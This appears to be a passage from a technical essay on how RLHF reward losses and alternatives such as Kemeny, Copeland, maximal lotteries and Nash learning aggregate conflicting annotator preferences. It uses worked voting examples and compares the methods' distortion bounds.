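A practitioner might object that these theorems concern toy models. A modern reward model has billions of parameters and adjusts its features during training, so perhaps it behaves as if each response's score were a free parameter.

The theorems use a model of fixed capacity and responses chosen to make that model fail, so they show that failures exist, not that they are common. None of them covers a deep network that learns its own features. For any finite dataset, a large enough network could in principle reproduce the free scores. It would then satisfy Pareto optimality on complete ballots, but it would also have all the failures of the Borda count.

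But besides fitting the training pairs, a reward model must score new responses, which requires relying on what responses have in common. Zhang and colleagues' reward models were about as confident on new pairs that annotators disagreed about as on those they agreed about, so the models did not behave as if each response's score could be set independently.

The *CharacterFlywheel* comparison described earlier is the closest thing to a direct test. Its reward models misranked about 29% of unanimous test pairs whether or not their training data included conflicting labels. The conflicting labels therefore did not seem to make the models worse at ranking unanimous pairs, and most of the errors were probably ordinary failures to generalise.

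A better test would train reward models of increasing size on a dataset with several labels per pair, once with all the labels and once with only the unanimous pairs. It would measure the share of unanimous *training* pairs that each model reverses. If that share falls to zero as models grow, the reply is right about the pairs in the dataset. If the model trained only on unanimous pairs ranks them correctly and the model trained on everything does not, fitting the disputed pairs is causing the reversals, as in Ge and colleagues' construction. The test should include pairs that differ by a single important detail, such as a corrected dose, because the failures in the theorems occur among near-copies, and an average over typical pairs could easily miss them.

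## Can a loss be built to apply a chosen voting rule?

A developer who doesn't want to use the Borda count can replace the Bradley–Terry loss, but no replacement can have every desirable property. No rule that picks winners from rankings and treats all annotators alike and all responses alike can both satisfy reinforcement and always elect the Condorcet winner when one exists. Developers can avoid this conflict by training towards Kemeny's rule, which returns a ranking, or maximal lotteries, which return probabilities.

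### What no rule can do

A scoring rule, such as plurality or Borda, gives each option a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot. H. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that scoring rules are the only rules for choosing winners that satisfy anonymity, neutrality (treating all options alike), reinforcement and a technical continuity condition. Borda is the only scoring rule that can be computed from pairwise tallies alone, so a developer who has only those tallies and wants all four properties has to use Borda.

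No scoring rule always elects the Condorcet winner, and the running example is enough to show that reinforcement prevents it. Reinforcement, stated to allow for ties, means that if two electorates have any winners in common, the merged electorate elects exactly those winners.

The nine annotators who joined the running example earlier (three each for B, A, C; A, C, B; and C, B, A) have symmetric ballots, so a rule that treats all annotators equally and all responses equally must declare a three-way tie. A is the Condorcet winner of the original 100, so it is the only response that wins in both groups. Reinforcement therefore requires the merged group of 109 to elect A, but that group's Condorcet winner is B.

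Young and Arthur Levenglick showed in 1978 that the conflict disappears if the result is a ranking. Kemeny's rule, named after John Kemeny, returns the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons. Young and Levenglick proved that it is the only neutral rule that satisfies reinforcement for rankings and a Condorcet condition, in essence that if a majority prefers a to b, the result never puts b immediately above a.

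In the example, the result for the 100 annotators is A, B, C. The result for the nine is a tie between their own three rankings, none of which is A, B, C. The two results have no ranking in common, so reinforcement doesn't restrict the merged result, which is B, A, C.

Training losses are sums over comparisons. If a loss depends only on the order of the scores and adds up over annotators, it satisfies reinforcement for rankings. If it also treats responses alike and meets the Condorcet condition, minimizing it must give Kemeny's rule. The Copeland rule violates reinforcement, so no loss of this kind can produce it. A developer who wants the Copeland rule has to combine the votes before computing the loss, as is done with majority labels.

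### A loss that counts disagreements

*Differential Voting*, by An and colleagues, proposes smooth losses for Kemeny's rule and the Copeland rule. Write d for the score of the response an annotator preferred minus the score of the one they rejected. The "soft Kemeny" loss for that comparison is

σ(−d/τ),

where the temperature τ controls the smoothing. As τ shrinks, the loss approaches 1 if the model ranks the pair the wrong way round and 0 if it ranks it correctly. The average loss then approaches the share of comparisons with which the ranking disagrees. An and colleagues prove that the minimisers approach a Kemeny ranking, or the best ranking the reward model can produce if it cannot produce that one.

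With free scores, τ does not have to shrink. As discussed earlier, σ(r(a) − r(b)) is the probability that a random ranking from the Plackett–Luce model puts a above b. The total soft Kemeny loss is therefore the expected number of disagreements of a random ranking, which can't be lower than the smallest number any ranking achieves. The loss approaches that minimum only as the probability of drawing a Kemeny ranking approaches 1, which requires ever larger gaps between scores.

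The soft Kemeny loss can favour A because each comparison adds at most 1 to the loss. Once B is far above C, raising B further hardly reduces the loss. B's 90–10 win over C then stops helping B against A, and the 51–49 vote between A and B decides which ranks higher.

The loss is not convex, and from equal scores, gradient descent at first raises B's score about 3.5 times as fast as A's. With τ = 1, A cannot overtake B until both are about four points above C. If training stops too early, or a penalty on large scores keeps their lead over C smaller than that, B stays ahead of A.

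### Does soft Copeland follow the Copeland rule?

The second loss is

−tanh(κ · (σ(d/τ) − ½)) + (λ/2) · d²,

where κ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes a win from a defeat, and λ penalises large gaps. (The paper writes β for κ.) Tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

For a single pair, An and colleagues prove that the best reward gap is finite and favours the majority's choice. The Bradley–Terry loss also favours the majority's choice here, so this result doesn't distinguish the two losses. For many options, An and colleagues prove that a score computed from the learned rewards approaches each option's number of wins minus losses. But an option wins here when the model gives it a higher reward than another option, not when a majority of voters prefer it, so the theorem doesn't establish that training produces the Copeland order.

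The formula suggests that it generally won't. As κ grows, the first term approaches −1 for every comparison the model ranks correctly and +1 for every one it gets wrong. Tiny gaps are enough for this, so the penalty becomes negligible. The total is then twice the number of disagreements minus a constant, which is Kemeny's objective again. At the other extreme, a strong penalty keeps all the gaps small enough that tanh and σ are nearly linear, so the loss ranks responses by Borda count if annotators compare every pair equally often.

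These rules can elect different responses, as an example with five responses shows. T beats P by 90 to 10, and every other majority is 51 to 49: P beats Q, R and S; Q beats R and S; R beats S and T; S beats T; and T beats Q. The Copeland rule elects P, which has three majority wins, because no other response has more than two. Kemeny and Borda both elect T. Soft Copeland on the individual labels therefore puts T first if either κ is very large or the penalty is very strong.

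### Checking the table and the experiments

The table of properties by An and colleagues contains a contradiction. It marks Kemeny's rule as always electing a Condorcet winner but not always electing an option that more than half of voters rank first. Such an option is always the Condorcet winner, so a rule that always elects Condorcet winners must elect it.

Kemeny's rule satisfies a local version of independence, though the table marks it as failing. Under this condition, removing the top-ranked or bottom-ranked option leaves the order of the rest unchanged. If the remaining options had a better order, putting the removed option back in its old place would improve the original ranking too.

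Some of the table's entries are correct only when scores are unconstrained. For example, the table lists as Pareto optimal a version of Kemeny's rule restricted to the rankings a linear reward can produce, but Ge and colleagues prove that this version is not.

An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial populations with five, seven or nine options and one free score per option. They varied the smoothing and used populations with a clear order, near-ties or cycles. Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable but was erratic when they were close. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the Bradley–Terry loss did. When they mixed several groups with different preferences, soft Kemeny always elected the Condorcet winner if there was one, while Bradley–Terry often did not.

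Bradley–Terry was reportedly far from the Kemeny ranking even in populations with a clear order. This is puzzling because Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all give the same ranking if a larger difference in utility always means a larger share of votes. Sampling noise or incomplete training probably explains part of the gap. No experiment used human labels or a language model.

### Leximax Copeland

Ge and colleagues build a ranking one position at a time instead of minimizing a loss, for reward models that are linear in fixed features. Their rule, *leximax Copeland*, considers the responses that some linear reward could rank first and gives first place to the one that beats the most others in pairwise majority votes. It then fills each later place in the same way, keeping the earlier places fixed. The full version, "subject to PO" (Pareto optimality), considers only rankings that respect every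 unanimous preference.

In the earlier example, the reward depends only on length and A is the longest response. A can come first and has the most majority wins, so the ranking is A, B, C. If B is instead the longest and A lies halfway between the others, no linear reward can put A first, and the ranking becomes B, A, C.

Ge and colleagues prove that the full version satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, and that it ranks a response first whenever more than half of annotators do. The winner also stays first if an annotator moves it up in their ranking. These guarantees assume that a linear reward could produce each annotator's ranking, which isn't true in the length example. Pairwise majority consistency applies only when a linear reward can also produce the majority ranking.

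The rule still violates reinforcement for rankings. Kemeny's rule restricted to linear rewards satisfies reinforcement but not Pareto optimality. If the developer adds Pareto optimality as a constraint, it no longer satisfies reinforcement.

To check whether a response can take the next place, the developer solves a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Ranking nine responses takes at most 45 linear programs. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts had at least 132,000 responses, and ranking them all in a single list could require nearly nine billion programs. Ge and colleagues present their results as theoretical and do not claim to outperform existing methods.

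### Training towards a lottery

Nash learning from human feedback treats alignment as a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, and a policy's payoff is the share of annotators who prefer its response minus the share who prefer the other. If M(a,b) = p(a,b) − p(b,a), the method looks for the policy π that maximises

min over π′ of Σ π(a) · M(a,b) · π′(b),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery.

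In the running example, M is 0.02 for A against B and 0.20 for A against C. A policy that always produces A beats every other policy on average, so the solution is A with certainty. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, when no pair is exactly tied, the game has a solution without randomness if and only if a Condorcet winner exists. Some responses can form a cycle without making the solution random, as long as another response beats them all.

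If three responses form a cycle with equal majorities, the solution produces each a third of the time. With unequal majorities, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats C by 80 to 20, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The solution is then 73% A, 24% B and 2% C.

Maximal lotteries also satisfy a version of reinforcement for lotteries. If two electorates produce the same lottery, the merged electorate produces it too. In the 109-voter example, one group's lottery picks A with certainty and the other's gives each option a one-third chance, so reinforcement does not constrain the merged group's lottery.

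Exact copies of a response don't change the other responses' probabilities, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can, however close they are. Suppose someone adds A′, a slightly edited version of A, to the running example. Sixty annotators prefer A′ to A, but two of A's supporters think the edit makes it worse than B. A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats A′ by 51 to 49, and A′ beats A by 60 to 40. The lottery then gives B a probability of 83%, and A and A′ about 8% each.

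A game can elect the Condorcet winner without using the exact margin as its payoff. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) studies games in which the payoff is a function Ψ of the share of votes. It proves that the game always elects a Condorcet winner exactly when Ψ is at least Ψ(½) for every share above one half and strictly less than Ψ(½) for every share below it. A preference model's estimates of the size of each majority can therefore be wrong, and the game will still elect the Condorcet winner as long as the estimates show the correct side winning, which is difficult when the vote is as close as 51–49.

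In the controlled experiments mentioned earlier, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to choose a favourite colour using 2,048 comparisons. In one simulated population, two people in five ranked red, green, blue and the other three ranked blue, red, green. Standard RLHF made the model answer red almost every time, as the Borda count predicts, while self-play training towards a maximal lottery made it answer blue. With green removed from the data, the RLHF model answered blue instead. When preferences formed a cycle, the lottery-trained model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model gave one arbitrary colour. These experiments demonstrate the theory cleanly, but they involved only three one-word answers, so they provide little evidence about open-ended text.

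### How much average utility does each method lose?

Gölz and colleagues also studied what happens when a developer limits drift from the starting model. The table compares results with and without this limit for large datasets. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility delivered, and η measures how sharply annotators' choices respond to utility.

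| Method | No limit on drift | Limited drift from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| RLHF, the two responses drawn independently | At least about η, at most of order η² | Can grow exponentially with η |
| RLHF, the two responses drawn in a correlated way | No upper bound | No upper bound |
| Any method with one comparison per annotator | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |

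The figure given as "about η/2" is exactly (η/2) · (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η). If annotators choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, η is about 4.6. Nash learning then achieves at least 1/2.34, or 43%, of the best average utility.

Some loss of average utility is unavoidable because the logistic curve understates strong preferences. At η = 4.6, suppose 19% of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Response a then wins about half of its comparisons with each rival, although its average utility is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08. If every other pair also splits evenly, no method can identify a from the comparisons, and with many responses it will probably choose a different one.

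Nash learning meets this bound because its policy wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every policy the drift limit allows. One of these is the policy with the highest average utility, and a policy that fell short of it by more than the bound allows would win less than half of their comparisons. The argument works for any drift limit because both players face the same one.

RLHF has no such protection, because it fits its rewards before the drift limit applies. In Gölz and colleagues' counterexample, a response c is common in the comparison data, but the starting model almost never produces it. Suppose η = 10 and one person in 1,000 values b at 1 and the other responses at 0, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Against c, b wins slightly more often than a because of its one strong supporter in 1,000. If c appears in the data more than about 1,100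 times as often as a or b, the comparisons with c outweigh those between a and b, and b gets a higher reward than a. The drift limit keeps RLHF from moving to c, so it concentrates on b, even though a has 100 times b's average utility and wins 73% of their direct comparisons.

The exponential result for RLHF requires an extreme mismatch between the data and the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the result for RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme rewards. Its conference version focuses on the mismatch, and its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential bound is better read as a warning about reusing old comparison data than as a forecast for ordinary training.

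Correlated sampling is worse because it can leave out the comparisons that would reveal a mistake. Gölz and colleagues build a chain of responses in which each one narrowly beats the one before but has lower average utility. For example, suppose η = 5 and three equal groups all value the first response at 0.33. One group values the second response at 0, and the other two value it at 0.49. Average utility falls to 0.325, yet the second response wins 50.9% of comparisons with the first, because the curve discounts the one large loss more than the two smaller gains. Repeating the step brings average utility arbitrarily close to zero.

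If the data consist almost entirely of comparisons between neighbours in this chain, the Bradley–Terry loss fits each small win, and the rewards rise along the whole chain. RLHF then picks the last response, which is the worst. Drawing responses independently prevents this, because any two common responses are then often compared with each other. Nash learning avoids it by using each pair's own win rate, however rarely the pair appears, although estimating win rates for the rarest pairs takes a lot of data.

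These are worst cases, so they don't imply that Nash learning gives higher average utility on every prompt. In the earlier variation on the running example, where 41 annotators rate B at 4 instead of 2, B has the higher average rating and Borda elects it, but Nash learning elects A.

Collecting more comparisons from each person could help, but only for methods that track who made them. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator can reveal the mix of preferences in a population, which would let a developer optimise any measure of welfare. Borda and maximal lotteries use only the pooled tallies, and Gölz and colleagues' lower bound applies to them however many comparisons each person makes.

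### Giving groups a proportional share

In the running example, Nash learning always outputs A, even for the 49 annotators who prefer B. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population's average, not any subgroup. The paper asks whether a developer can obtain the same guarantee for several overlapping groups at once by having a chatbot use saved instructions or memory to respond differently to different users.

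*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) keeps a single policy but makes its probabilities reflect how many people support each response. It shows that pairwise comparisons limit what the population can look like, even without annotator identities. In the running example, 51 annotators prefer A to B, so at most 51 can rank A first. By the same reasoning, at most 49 can rank B first and at most 10 can rank C first. No one actually ranks C first, but the alternative ballots given at the outset have the same tallies and ten first choices for C, so the tallies cannot rule out that possibility.

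Dividing each limit by the sum of the limits gives one simple proportional lottery, with 46% for A, 45% for B and 9% for C. Both camps get a share, but the model also sometimes produces C, which half of the annotators rank last. The paper's method satisfies monotonicity and Pareto efficiency, and an adjustable setting moves it from proportional shares towards always choosing the Condorcet winner. A proportional policy seems suited to matters of taste, where variety does no harm, but is a poor choice for medical advice, where a user needs the best answer every time.

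### What the alternatives cost

Finding an exact Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every long list. The soft loss avoids the search, but gradient descent may stop at a worse ranking. A maximal lottery over a fixed list can be computed with a single linear program. A language model has no fixed list of responses, so Nash learning trains it by self-play, comparing the model's own samples with one another. Judging every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28 comparisons, while a reward model computes only eight scores.

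Every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner is unstable in a close vote, since two annotators switching from A to B would reverse the result. A drift penalty reduces this instability for the lottery, as described earlier.

The methods also differ in how easily a developer can explain a result. With Leximax Copeland, the developer can give a reason for each position, such as "A won two majority votes and could come first". With a soft loss, the result depends on τ, κ, λ and when training stopped. An and Du warn that soft constraints "may fail silently" and that expressive models may hide violations. Developers using such a loss should therefore count how many majorities and unanimous preferences the trained model reverses, rather than rely on the name of the loss.

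The preference models behind these games have been tested at larger scale. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using a preference model that can represent cycles. In its simplest form, the preference model places each response on a circle, and a response beats any other that is less than half a turn behind it, so three evenly spaced responses form a cycle. The full version uses three such circles and needs one pass per response rather than one per pair.

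Their method scores each response against the rest of its group on each circle, normalises the three results separately and adds them with learned weights. The table shows length-corrected win rates against a reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares responses. SPPO and GPO are earlier methods that also compare a model's own samples.

| Training method | With a Bradley–Terry reward model | With the cyclic preference model |
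|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| GPO | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| GRPO | 41.9% | not reported |
| Umer and colleagues' method | not applicable | 56.5% |

The new method has a large lead, but this does not seem to come from its ability to represent cycles, since SPPO and GPO both did slightly worse with the cyclic model. More likely causes are separate normalisation and a monitor that intervenes when one circle begins to dominate. The test also used a single AI judge, so it measures how well the model satisfies one voter, not how it treats people who disagree.
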